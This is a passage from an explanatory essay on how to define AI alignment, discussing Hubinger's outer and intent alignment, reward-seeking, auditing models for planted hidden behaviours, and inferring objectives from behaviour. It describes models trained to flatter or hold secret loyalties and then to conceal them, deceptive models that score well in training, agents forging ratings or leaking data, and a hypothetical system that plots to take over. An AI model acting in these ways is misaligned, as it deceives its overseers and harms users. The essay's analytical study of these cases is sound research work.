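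In his later essay, Turner compares a loss function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. He distinguishes an agent that cares about diamonds from one that cares about a grader's estimate of how many diamonds a plan will produce. The second agent has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader, and Turner was 95% confident that any such grader can be fooled. Designers who build the second agent must therefore defend the grader against it. Turner would rather train the agent to care about diamonds directly.

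None of this contradicts Hubinger's diagram, whose arrows mean only that certain conditions would be enough. Turner objects that meeting those conditions is harder than solving the original problem. His case against outer alignment is stronger than his case for his own route, though, because he doesn't know how to choose rewards that reliably produce an agent that cares about diamonds.

Turner also narrowed the argument in 2023, adding a note that it concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from its rewards without learning a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports an objection from the essayist gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner had also assumed that an agent learns about the world before it learns about reward. But language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning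 begins, so they may already have thoughts about it that training can strengthen. Turner has accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still does not expect it.

### Can anyone measure a motive?

If alignment depends on what a model is trying to do, developers need a way to find that out. One test of the available methods is to plant a hidden behaviour in a model and see whether an investigator can find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) did this with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country.

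The researchers trained each behaviour into models in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the model had shown it. Many of these models revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to reveal it. One method used only examples of answers that didn't reveal the behaviour. The other, KTO, also penalised answers that did, and worked better. Applying each combination of the two initial and two further training methods to 14 behaviours produced 56 models.

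The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could write up to 25,000 tokens (word fragments). It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the audit 16 times for each model and tool.

| Investigator's tools | Successful audits |
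|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and many varied openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat and many samples of what the model expects a user to write | 53.2% |
| Chat and many passages of plain text to continue | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts and collected the answers. When the investigator had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone. All three tools work only on a model's text. Honesty steering instead changes the model's internals by adding a fixed pattern to its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. It made the audits worse.

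Other internal tools did somewhat better. The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and then only on discreet answers, but made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. Most of the success of plain text completion also came from models trained on documents, where it found the behaviour more than 80% of the time. Its advantage largely disappeared on models trained on conversations and then with KTO.

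These figures are low for a safety check, and they overstate success in one respect, because an investigator with ten guesses doesn't know which is right. A stronger investigator might do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues also found that investigators often didn't benefit from tools that could turn up strong clues. They failed to use the tool, missed the clue among the noise or drew no conclusion from it.

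The experiment also measures something slightly different from motive, because its answer key lists behaviours. An investigator who writes "this model flatters people" gets full marks without explaining why. The model could flatter to win approval, to be kind, or out of habit with no further aim.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, also from 2026, are a more direct attempt to read what goes on inside a model. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe the method and criticise it. It uses two adapted copies of the model under study. The first copy takes an activation from one layer and describes it in English. The second reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the original activation, ĥ the rebuilt one and h̄ the average over many activations, the score is

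1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a system that always answers with the average scores 0. Scores for three Claude models were about 0.6 to 0.8.

The result most relevant to motives came from a simple task in which the model could game its reward. An English description of the model's activations stated that even numbers were rewarded. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized", turned both versions of the description back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model's answers changed accordingly. In a similar test, the model was about to end a line of verse with "rabbit". After the researchers edited the description, it ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

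These edits show that the internal state affects what the model does, which a fluent description alone could not show. They don't show that the state is a motive. Šekrst and Geld point out that the model would respond in the same way if the state were a belief, a record of the task instructions or a leaning towards certain answers. They also object to the training criterion, under which a description succeeds if the second copy can use it to rebuild the activation. A description can do that without being true, just as a shelf mark identifies a library book without describing its contents. The first copy was initially trained to summarise the preceding text, and a penalty during later training keeps it close to that style, so readable English is no evidence of accuracy.

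Developers can therefore sometimes find a planted behaviour, and sometimes change a model's decision by editing its internal state, but they can't yet determine what an unfamiliar model is trying to do.

### Two models with the same behaviour

Some researchers would object to defining alignment by motives even if we could measure motives perfectly. Suppose two helpdesk agents give the same reply to every possible input, but one wants to help and the other wants high ratings. They will have the same effect on every customer, so these researchers would see no reason to call only one of them aligned.

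This objection also matters in practice. If developers penalise suspicious internal structure during training, training can find another model with the same bad behaviour whose internals no longer look suspicious. This is a risk with any detector that gives different verdicts on models with identical behaviour. According to a researcher at ARC (the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded), most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of the code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If a model's weights were scrambled like that, developers could not read its motives from them.

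The researcher proposes watching the model throughout training and recording each new structure as it forms, before anything can hide it. The aim is to use these records to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically, without having to see it fail. ARC has a method that estimates the average output of simple, randomly chosen networks more efficiently than sampling does, but no such method for trained language models. The researcher describes the work on identifying structure as full of half-baked thoughts.

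Under this plan, we still estimate behaviour, using the internals as evidence. That addresses most of the practical worry, because nobody ever observes a model's reply to every input. Two agents that have agreed in 3 million test conversations may behave differently when the key turns up, and what they are trying to do is a good clue to which one will use it.

If two agents agree on every possible input, including those that contain the key, the objection is right about their effects until someone changes them. But companies retrain their agents, give them new tools and let them think for longer. A policy describes only the present system, so an agent that wants ratings and an agent that wants to help could have the same policy today and respond quite differently to the same upgrade. A company that plans to upgrade its agent therefore has a reason to care about the agent's motive, even if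 it already knows the whole policy.

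## Whether the definition picks out a definite objective and a definite set of policies

The helpdesk company has to know which policies are optimal for customer ratings before it can apply Hubinger's test to them. To test an agent, it also has to know which objective the agent is pursuing. Several researchers have argued that Hubinger's definitions do not determine either the policies or the objective.

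### A model and its harmful twin

A commenter named Ofer argued that almost no loss function can be aligned at optimum, because that requires every model with the lowest achievable loss to be aligned. For any such model M, we can imagine a twin, M′, that gives the same answer to every input but begins each run by hacking its computer's operating system. The loss depends only on the answers, so M′ is also optimal. M′ is clearly not aligned, so the loss function fails the requirement.

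Ofer allowed for two exceptions. First, if no model attains the lowest loss, there is no M to copy. Second, the loss might depend on something besides the answers. Many losses penalize complicated models, for example, and M′ might be more complicated than M.

The twin M′ can exist even though Hubinger's 𝓜 is the set of functions from inputs to outputs, and M and M′ are the same function. A function doesn't try to do anything, so to ask whether it is aligned we have to imagine a machine that computes it, and M′ is one such machine.

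When Ofer raised a similar example in another discussion, Hubinger answered that the definition is abstract, so we can count effects like hacking as part of the model's output. M and M′ then have different outputs, but M′ is still optimal unless the loss also takes the added outputs into account. An imitation loss could do so, at least in theory, because the person being imitated doesn't hack the computer, and a model that does is a worse imitation. A loss based on customer ratings couldn't. Customers don't see the operating system, so they would give an agent that hacked it and then solved the problem the same rating as one that only solved the problem.

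### Answers learned by heart

Hubinger's condition of infinite data covers every data point the model ever encounters. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, thought Hubinger must mean every data point it could encounter, since otherwise a model could memorise the answers. Suppose the helpdesk agent will receive 40 million messages before the company retires it. A lookup table could hold the ideal reply to each of them and the instruction "delete the mailbox" for any other message. The table would have perfect loss because it would give the ideal reply to every message the agent actually receives.

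Hubinger replied that he meant only the inputs the model actually receives. The inputs it could receive are harder to define, and he thought he didn't need to include them. Another reader pressed Ngo's point, arguing that a model that memorises a finite set of answers always achieves perfect loss but doesn't intuitively seem intent aligned. If such a model is never intent aligned, then no objective is outer aligned.

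Hubinger's choice makes the test stricter than it looks, because every optimal model has to be intent aligned, and more models count as optimal when there are fewer inputs to get right. If only the 40 million messages count, the optimal models include every table that handles those messages well, whatever it would do with others. Hubinger could defend such a table because it never in fact deletes a mailbox, but the verdict on an objective would then depend on which messages customers happen to send. If customers would give top ratings to a harmful answer to one unusual question, ratings could still pass the test as long as nobody asked that question.

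Hubinger's definition for reinforcement learning refers to the MDP the agent actually experiences. Ngo asked whether that meant in training or in deployment, and how a changing world could be an MDP at all. Hubinger chose deployment, and thought that a sufficiently detailed state could include the changes. He was more worried that the reward might not be defined over the whole world. For instance, it is hard to say what rating the helpdesk agent earns if it sets up a second AI system to pose as a customer. Hubinger conceded that outer alignment starts to break down as a concept where the reward has no definite value.

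### Training data and deployment data

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thought we have to judge an objective together with its training data. He took outer alignment to mean that any system that performs well in training also performs well in deployment.

One of Wentworth's examples is evolution, which selected people for reproducing in an environment without contraceptive pills. Willingness to take the pill didn't reduce reproduction there, so the best possible result of that training could include that willingness. Wentworth therefore classes birth control as an outer alignment failure. Hubinger leaves out the training environment and considers which policy is best for the objective wherever the system ends up. The best policy for reproducing today doesn't involve the pill, so by his definition birth control isn't an outer alignment failure.

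Wentworth and Hubinger also disagree about deceptive alignment. Suppose a deceptive model gets the best possible score in training. Wentworth counts this as a failure of outer alignment, because the objective and the training data together allowed a bad model to score best. Hubinger thinks the objective may be fine, because the model must eventually give a bad answer to some input and so was never optimal.

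Wentworth objected that "infinite data" doesn't specify how much of the data comes from training and how much from deployment. Hubinger replied that the proportions don't matter in supervised learning, where every example comes with a correct answer, because a model with perfect loss is right about every data point, however rare. Wentworth gave medical scans as a counterexample. Two patients can have identical scans although only one of them has cancer, so the best a model can do is predict the more common outcome for that scan. Suppose 60% of the patients with a certain scan have cancer in the training data, but only 30% in the hospital that uses the system. If training data make up 98% of the total, 59.4% of these patients have cancer and the optimal model diagnoses it. If training data make up 25%, only 37.5% do and the optimal model doesn't diagnose it.

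Hubinger said he wanted a definition that eliminates generalisation problems. Wentworth thought the definition should separate those problems from others, and that Hubinger's version worked only where they never came up. Hubinger could settle the case of the scans by counting only deployment data, as he does for reinforcement learning. But the optimal model would then depend on which hospital buys the system, and he had wanted the definition to describe a property of the loss function alone.

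Counting only training data has a worse result. Rohin Shah gave the example of a robot that trains in places without lava, on a reward that happens to give 100 points for walking on lava. This reward is outer aligned if only training data count. A robot that later heads for lava whenever it can is pursuing that reward, so it looks inner aligned as well. Shah's own scheme rules out this robot because the scheme separately requires acceptable behaviour in deployment.

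### Which world the predictor is in

The right answer for a language model is often unclear. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, learned to continue text from the internet, but most prompts people could write don't appear there. In *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, Lukas Finnveden suggests several ways to define the ideal continuations of such prompts. One is to update a universal prior on the training text and use its predictions. Another is to ask how people would continue the text if they became extremely good at predicting it.

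His most elaborate suggestion is to take every way history could have gone since, say, the creation of the internet, weighted by quantum probabilities. In some of those histories, researchers train the same model on the same text and then test it on text it hasn't seen. That unseen text would define the right answers. Finnveden wasn't sure how well this would work for strange prompts. A prompt containing the factors of RSA-2048, for example, might appear only in very peculiar histories.

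A predictor might also conclude that it is inside a simulation and predict whatever the simulators want it to see. Finnveden treats this like the worry about the universal prior, and judges the predictor in the world it is actually in. If that world isn't a simulation, a predictor that acts as if it were in one is not optimal.

One commenter found this unsatisfying, because nobody can tell from the inside whether they are in a simulation. A model could meet the standard only by assuming that it isn't in one, which seems like a defect. Finnveden replied that infinite data would include some interference by the simulators, and that simulators who never interfere don't matter. He agreed that no real model will have such data. His position is consistent with the rest of Hubinger's approach. Just as the optimal helpdesk policy sends a key that no agent knows, an optimal predictor can be right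 about its world without being able to find out.

Abram Demski thought that "prediction" wasn't a definite optimisation target. There is nothing specific to optimise until somebody supplies a prior, or some other way to weigh unseen cases. If we use the actual future to weigh them, prediction is outer aligned, but only because the whole difficulty is now in predicting the future well.

There is also more than one way to add up the loss. Suppose some string of text would drive GPT-3's testers mad and make them hand it control of the world. The policy with the lowest total loss over all time might output that string once and then arrange to receive only easy questions. Finnveden prefers to define an optimal model as one that gives the right answer to every question it gets. The string is a wrong answer, so such a model never outputs it. He argued that supervised training works roughly like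 this, because it penalises a wrong answer even when easy questions follow. Shah tentatively agreed about ordinary training, but thought developers who also tune the settings of the training process could get the opposite result.

A model could still answer every question correctly and do harm by some other route, as M′ does. Finnveden deliberately ignores such routes when he judges outer alignment, but Hubinger counts them as outputs. Shah saw problems with both choices. If every route counts, the optimal model takes over the world to get easy questions. If only the intended route counts, the model may be unable to do harm, so calling its loss aligned means little.

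Shah illustrated this with an image classifier whose loss swaps the labels for dogs and cats. If the new loss is aligned, then alignment has little to do with what people want. If it isn't, the original loss shouldn't count as aligned either, since its categories could surely be better. Finnveden would call the classifier with swapped labels aligned but less useful, though he had some sympathy for the view that the question makes no sense.

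### Every optimal policy, or at least one

Suppose the company has settled all this, and two policies tie for the best rating at 8.0. Both solve the customer's problem, but one also sends the customer's address book to a stranger without the customer ever noticing. Ratings fail Hubinger's test because one of the optimal policies is misaligned.

The alignment researcher Jacob Hilton has informally restated outer alignment in reinforcement learning as requiring that some aligned policy get a higher average reward on the training distribution than any unaligned policy. Although this mentions only one aligned policy, it is equivalent to requiring that every best policy be aligned, provided a best policy exists and both tests use the same data. If every best policy is aligned, any one of them outscores all the unaligned policies. Conversely, if an aligned policy outscores all the unaligned ones,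 no unaligned policy can be best. Ratings therefore fail Hilton's test too, since the honest policy doesn't score higher than the one that leaks the address book.

The tests give different results if there is no optimal policy. Suppose the unaligned policies earn 9, 9.9, 9.99 and so on, without ever reaching 10. No policy is optimal, so it is trivially true that every optimal policy is aligned, and the ratings pass Hubinger's test but fail Hilton's. A finite MDP always has an optimal policy, so this can only happen outside finite MDPs.

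It would be genuinely weaker to require only that some optimal policy is aligned.

| Ratings of the policies | Every best policy is aligned | An aligned policy outscores every unaligned one | Some best policy is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned 8.0, unaligned 7.8 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Aligned 8.0, unaligned 8.0 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Aligned 8.0, unaligned 9, 9.9, 9.99, … | Passes | Fails | Fails |

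One person who discussed Wentworth's argument favoured something like the weaker test, because he thought it practically impossible to find an objective whose optimal policies are all aligned. If at least one optimal policy is aligned, developers can try to steer training towards it with better data; otherwise, they need a different objective. The distinction is useful, but an objective can pass the weaker test just by scoring harmful and harmless behaviour equally. For example, if every conversation gets a rating of 5, all policies are optimal, including the aligned ones.

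### Every policy is optimal for something

To judge an agent by Hubinger's definition of intent alignment, the company first has to infer the agent's behavioural objective. There are far too many candidates. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use a construction like the bottle cap's trivial objective for any policy π without randomness:

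R_π(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows π earns 1 at every step, so from any starting state its value is

V(π, s) = 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

No policy can earn more than 1 per step, so π is optimal. It is also the only optimal policy, because a policy that chooses differently in some state earns 0 on its first step from that state and can't make up the loss. The same construction works for an agent that solves problems, one that flatters and one that forges its ratings. If a policy depends on earlier events, we can include the whole history in the state.

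A constant reward fits the observed behavior just as well. If R(s, a) = c everywhere, every policy has the value c/(1 − γ), so every policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with this reward could do anything, including whatever we saw it do.

Under Hubinger's definition, an agent is intent aligned if the optimal policy for its behavioural objective is impact aligned. If that objective is R_π, the optimal policy is the agent's own policy π, so the agent is intent aligned exactly when it is impact aligned. It is also automatically capability robust, because it earns a perfect score in every situation. The constant reward works no better, because it makes every policy optimal. If the definition requires every optimal policy to be harmless, then no agent is intent aligned, and if it requires only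 one, then every agent is intent aligned.

Hubinger obviously didn't have such objectives in mind. But they fit the agent's behaviour exactly, so "perfect inverse reinforcement learning" needs some basis other than that behaviour for rejecting them.

Definitions that judge an objective are less exposed to this problem. The company wrote down the ratings, so it doesn't have to infer them. Hubinger defines outer alignment through intent alignment, but he could leave that step out and require every model that performs optimally on the objective to be impact aligned. He would still need the inferred objective to separate bad aims from honest mistakes when judging agents.

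### The well-meaning researcher

A reviewer of Hubinger's post tried to picture an agent that is intent aligned but still causes a catastrophe, and thought of an AI researcher who is unwittingly building a dangerous AI. According to Hubinger's diagram, intent alignment and capability robustness together are enough for impact alignment, so the researcher must lack capability robustness. The reviewer couldn't see in what sense, since the researcher may be excellent at the job and no agent can do well in every unfamiliar situation.

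Whether the researcher counts as capability robust depends on how well an agent has to perform to qualify. If an agent has to avoid every disaster, the researcher doesn't qualify, but the implication shown by the arrow in the diagram is then true almost by definition. If an agent only has to be as skilled as anyone could reasonably expect, the researcher may qualify, in which case the implication is false.

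It also depends on what an observer thinks the researcher wants.

| Objective that the observer infers | Does the optimal policy build the dangerous AI? | Intent aligned? | Capability robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that helps people | No | Yes | No |
| The most powerful AI possible | Yes | No | Yes, if the AI is powerful enough |
| Doing exactly what the researcher did | Yes | No | Yes |

The researcher's actions are the same in every row. Most people would choose the first row because they know what researchers are usually like, and perhaps because they have talked to this one.

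### Watching the agent in other environments

An observer could learn more by changing the agent's surroundings. Amin and Singh accept that some ambiguity will always remain, because multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it never changes which policies are optimal. Other ambiguities arise because the observer has seen the agent in too few settings. If an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x, square y might be worthless to it, or merely worth less than x. The observer can find out by building a maze in which x is far away and y is close.

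They prove their strongest result for an "omnipotent experimenter", who can decide where every action leads. The experimenter first finds the agent's favourite state by pairing up the states and letting the agent choose one from each pair. Each round halves the number of candidates. The same method finds the worst state. If we give the worst state a reward of 0 and the best a reward of 1, the experimenter can measure every other state's reward by letting the agent either stay there or take a gamble between the best and the worst.

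Suppose the helpdesk agent's best state is a forged rating, worth 1, and its worst is an angry customer, worth 0. If it would rather keep a solved problem than take a gamble with a 50% chance of a forged rating and an angry customer otherwise, a solved problem is worth at least 0.5. If it accepts the gamble when the chance of a forged rating is 75%, a solved problem is worth at most 0.75. Each experiment halves the remaining range, and a single experiment can test all the states at once. With 1,000 states, about 30 experiments are enough to recover the whole reward to within 0.001, of which 10 find the best state, 10 find the worst and 10 test the gambles. The number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε) for d states and an error of ε.

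In ordinary helpdesk work, an agent without the key behaves the same way whether its objective is to solve problems or to get high ratings. An experimenter could find out which it is by letting the agent choose between the two.

Amin and Singh's method relies on demanding assumptions. The states and actions are finite and stay the same in every environment, the reward depends only on the state, and the experimenter sees what the agent would do in every state. The agent must also behave optimally in each environment separately, so it can't make mistakes or pretend. Even then, no experiment can exclude a constant reward, so Amin and Singh don't require the method to recognise an agent that is truly indifferent. The method avoids R_π only because the reward can't depend on actions or on the environment. If it could, "1 for whatever this agent does in each environment" would fit all 30 experiments.

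Amin and Singh agree that nobody has this much control in practice, so they also study an experimenter who can only choose from a limited set of environments. They recommend picking the environment guaranteed to eliminate the most candidate rewards, then repeating this with the rewards that remain. In their simulations, the experimenter could move the walls of a maze but couldn't, for example, make one step carry the agent from a bottom corner to a top corner.

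A commenter on *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* proposed using the omnipotent experimenter to define the mesa-objective as an objective that fits what the agent does in every physically possible environment. A behavioural objective would only have to fit the environments that somebody has tried. Demski's version of intent alignment, which uses the mesa-objective, would then refer to something definite, even though nobody could carry out the experiment.

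Another commenter doubted that anyone can put the same agent into arbitrary environments, because the boundary between agent and environment exists only in our descriptions. For example, if the helpdesk agent keeps a file of notes to itself, the experimenter has to decide whether the file is part of the agent or part of the environment to be varied, and that choice could affect the inferred objective. The first commenter accepted that any boundary is arbitrary but replied that without one we can't say whose objective we are asking about. Demski thought the boundary was not a problem during training, when developers control both sides of it, but he thought it was unrealistic to check every environment.

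### Aims and mistakes

Real agents make mistakes, so an observer has two things to infer at once. Armstrong and Mindermann call the second one the planner. A planner p is a function that takes an objective and returns a policy, and it includes all of the agent's skills, biases and blunders. The observer knows the policy π and looks for a planner and an objective that satisfy

p(R) = π

Any objective whatsoever can satisfy this with a suitable planner. Here are four explanations of the agent that deleted a customer's mailbox, besides the sensible one that it was trying to help and misread a command:

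| Planner | Objective |
|---|---|
| Ignores its objective and always follows π | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | R_π |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −R_π |
| Does with any objective what the sensible planner would do with its opposite | The opposite of helping |

All of these predict exactly the same behaviour. Watching the agent in more environments won't help, because each explanation covers the agent's whole policy.

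Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that writes out the planner and the objective. Applying the planner to the objective gives π, so no explanation can be much shorter than π itself. But once we have π, it takes only a few more lines to write down R_π or a planner that ignores its objective, so these absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. Reversing both the planner and the objective also takes only a few lines, so simplicity can't distinguish an agent that wants to help from one that wants to do harm but always acts against that aim.

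They argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is longer, because it has to specify how strong each of the agent's biases is in each situation, and people don't agree on what is irrational. They admit that all these comparisons depend on the programming language, since somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Their result applies to languages in which simple operations, such as reversing a reward, have short programs.

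People nevertheless infer each other's aims all the time and often agree about what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they couldn't have learned these "normative assumptions" from observation alone. They hope a few such assumptions would be enough for a machine to infer the rest.

This is a serious problem for Hubinger's definition of intent alignment, which works only if an observer can tell the agent's mistakes from its aims. Telling them apart requires assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which "perfect inverse reinforcement learning" doesn't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about inferring what humans want, but their argument applies to any agent. For an AI system, a developer can at least add evidence from its training and internals.

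### Aims and beliefs

An agent's behaviour in one environment may not reveal what it will do in another, even if an observer knows what the agent wants and the agent makes no errors of reasoning. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an AI system has a model of how the world works and always takes the action with the highest expected utility according to that model. The paper also assumes that the system is "grounded", meaning that the system correctly predicts what each of its decisions would lead to in the environment where people have observed it.

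In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that agree about everything in the original environment, including how often each treatment works at each blood pressure. Their equations imply these rates of success:

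| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Original environment, both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, according to one model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, according to the other | 80% | 40% |

The AI will prescribe B to the new patients if it has learned one model and A if it has learned the other, and nothing in its past behaviour shows which it has learned.

They prove exactly when an observer can rule a decision out. If a treatment either works or fails, and the AI knows nothing else about the patient, the observer can be sure that the AI won't choose A if and only if

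P_B(z, works) + P_A(z, fails) > 1

where z is the blood pressure that the drug produces. Here P_B(z, works) is the share of patients in the original environment who would have that blood pressure and recover if they took B, and P_A(z, fails) is the share who would have it and not recover if they took A. In the example the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the observer can't rule out A. If 90% of the original patients had that blood pressure, the two shares could be 0.8 and 0.5, and the observer could. Behaviour therefore tells us most about new conditions that were already common. If the AI knows only that something about blood pressure will change, without knowing how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision.

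The optimal policy in Hubinger's sense depends on how the treatments really work, so the AI's beliefs don't affect it. But the AI's beliefs do make it harder to infer its objective from its behaviour. If the AI prescribes A to the new patients and they do badly, it may have a bad objective or only a false belief. The same problem arises with the well-meaning researcher, because someone who wanted a catastrophe could have built exactly the same system as someone who wrongly believed it was safe.

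Bellot and colleagues prove a similar limit for fairness. By their definition, an AI intends to be fair if, according to its own model of the world, changing a person's group would make no difference to the expected utility of its decisions. However an AI behaves, it could believe this, so behaviour alone can never show that it intends to be unfair.

These results assume that the observer knows the AI's utility function. But training may have given the medical AI its own notion of health, different from the medical test that doctors record. If the AI's notion agrees with the test at least 90% of the time when the test shows a healthy patient, its past choices still put some limits on what it might do with the new patients, but looser ones than before. If the observer can't assume any connection between the two, those choices put no limit on what the AI will do in a new environment.

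## Whether it matters that optimal policies cannot be computed

An objective can have a definite optimal policy that no machine will ever compute. In 2018 Wei Dai and Paul Christiano disagreed about whether a definition of alignment should rely on such an ideal. Dai wanted something more precise than "trying to do what we want", because he couldn't tell which errors Christiano would excuse. One of his examples, in the discussion of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, was an AI system that is asked to make money and hacks into a bank, not knowing that its user thinks this is wrong. Christiano attributed this error to a lack of competence. Dai proposed instead that a system is X% aligned if, given infinite computation, it would achieve X% of the greatest value physically possible.

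Christiano first objected that this measures how well a design solves an unrealistic problem. Given infinite computing power, one could copy human brains in great detail and run the copies very fast, which has little in common with the methods he thought promising. Dai answered that such copies seemed to pass Christiano's own test, since they would be trying to do what people want. He also saw no harm in a definition that ignores competition and the limits of computers, since people could agree on it first and then define "feasibly aligned" or "competitively aligned".

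Christiano's second, stronger objection was that Dai's definition describes what a system would do with infinite computation, but not what it does when someone actually runs it. Christiano suggested calling the idealised property "asymptotically aligned" and keeping "aligned" for the system as implemented. His example of real misalignment was a system that secretly plots to kill everyone if it is too weak. It might behave perfectly with infinite computation, but nobody will run it that way.

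Dai had himself made a similar complaint about Christiano's earlier proposal to specify an AI system's goal indirectly, through a very complex utility function. In 2018, Christiano still thought that the right version of this function would reward a system for accepting human correction. But he granted that he could not infer from this how a real agent would behave, and recalled that Dai had raised the point at the time.

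The plotting system makes it hard to add a feasibility requirement to the definition afterwards. If "feasibly aligned" means aligned under infinite computation and practical to build, the plotting system could qualify. If it means that the system behaves well with the computation it actually has, that condition is enough by itself, and the definition no longer needs to mention infinite computation.

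### Missing information and missing computation

A real agent can fall short of the optimal policy because it lacks information or because it can't work out what its information implies. The helpdesk agent without the 128-bit administrator key lacks information. A faster computer wouldn't help it, because nothing it can observe depends on the key. If the server displays a scrambled version of the key, the agent has all the information it needs but can't unscramble the key in time.

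Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measure how much an optimal policy reveals about the world. They consider an environment with n states and m possible actions in each. At first, an observer considers every set of transition probabilities equally likely. The observer then learns which policy is optimal for some reward that depends on the state and isn't the same everywhere. This provides exactly

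n log₂ m bits

of information about the environment. The result holds for finite horizons, for discounted rewards and for average rewards.

The proof is mostly counting. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ deterministic policies. If we swap the effects of two actions in one state, a policy that takes the first action there does exactly as well as the otherwise identical policy that takes the second did before the swap. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, and in almost every environment only one policy is optimal. Learning which policy is optimal leaves 1/mⁿ of the possible environments. With three states and two actions there are eight policies, so the observer gains three bits.

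The same count applies to the key, though the server isn't a typical environment of this kind. Entering the key takes 128 choices between 0 and 1, so the policy that gets them all right contains 128 bits of information about the server. An agent can only get those bits from the server or from somebody who knows the key, but the textbook optimal policy is defined as if they were already available.

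We can remove this advantage by averaging over all possible keys, as bounded optimality does, but without limiting the machine. The best policy is then the one an agent with unlimited computation would follow if it knew only what the helpdesk agent knows.

| Standard | No trace of the key | Scrambled key on display |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal in the actual environment | Forges ratings | Forges ratings |
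| Optimal given what the agent knows, with unlimited computation | Solves problems | Forges ratings |
| Best program for the company's machine, averaged over keys | Solves problems | Solves problems, as far as anybody knows |

Hubinger asks for the optimal policy on "the actual MDP that it experiences", which puts him in the first row. Christiano's tentative definition of asymptotic alignment is closer to the second row. In it, the system has infinite computation and perfect information about its operator, including what the operator knows about the world, but not perfect information about the world itself. The third row is Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality.

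People who call optimal policies unrealistic may therefore have either of two objections. One is that the policy contains a key nobody has told the agent. Moving to the second row answers this objection, and the definition can still idealise computation. The other is that no machine can carry out the reasoning, and answering it requires the third row or a definition that doesn't mention an optimum.

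The best-known agent of the second kind is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards. It gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of about 2^(−ℓ), discards programs that conflict with what it has seen, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward under the remaining programs. It would unscramble the key at once. But if it had no information about a randomly chosen key, it would have to guess, with a slight preference for simple keys such as 128 zeros.

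No computer, however large, can run AIXI. Applying the weights exactly requires determining which programs eventually produce the right output and which run forever without doing so, and no algorithm can do that for every program. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that AIXI isn't even computable in the limit, meaning that no program that keeps revising its prediction of AIXI's next action is guaranteed to settle eventually on the right one. They also showed that, for any ε above zero, such a program exists for an agent whose expected reward is within ε of AIXI's.

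### How hard the optimum is to find

Most definitions of alignment by the optimal policy don't require anything as extreme as AIXI. For a finite decision process, the difficulty of finding an optimal policy depends on what the agent can observe and how long it acts. Complexity theorists usually study the yes-or-no question of whether, given a description of the process and a number K, some policy has an expected reward of at least K. Finding an optimal policy is at least as hard as answering that question.

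Complexity theorists sort computational questions into classes. A computer can answer the questions in P in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question's description. For questions in NP, it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. PSPACE contains the questions it can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if that takes exponentially long. NEXP is like NP but allows exponential time for the check. A question is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it.

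| What the agents observe | Horizon | Is there a policy worth at least K? |
|---|---|---|
| One agent sees the whole state | Finite, infinite with discounting, or infinite with average reward | P-complete |
| One agent sees nothing | Finite | NP-complete |
| One agent sees part of the state | Finite, and shorter than the number of states | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents see different parts | Finite, and shorter than the number of states | NEXP-complete |
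| One agent has only probabilistic information about the state | Infinite or indefinite | Undecidable |

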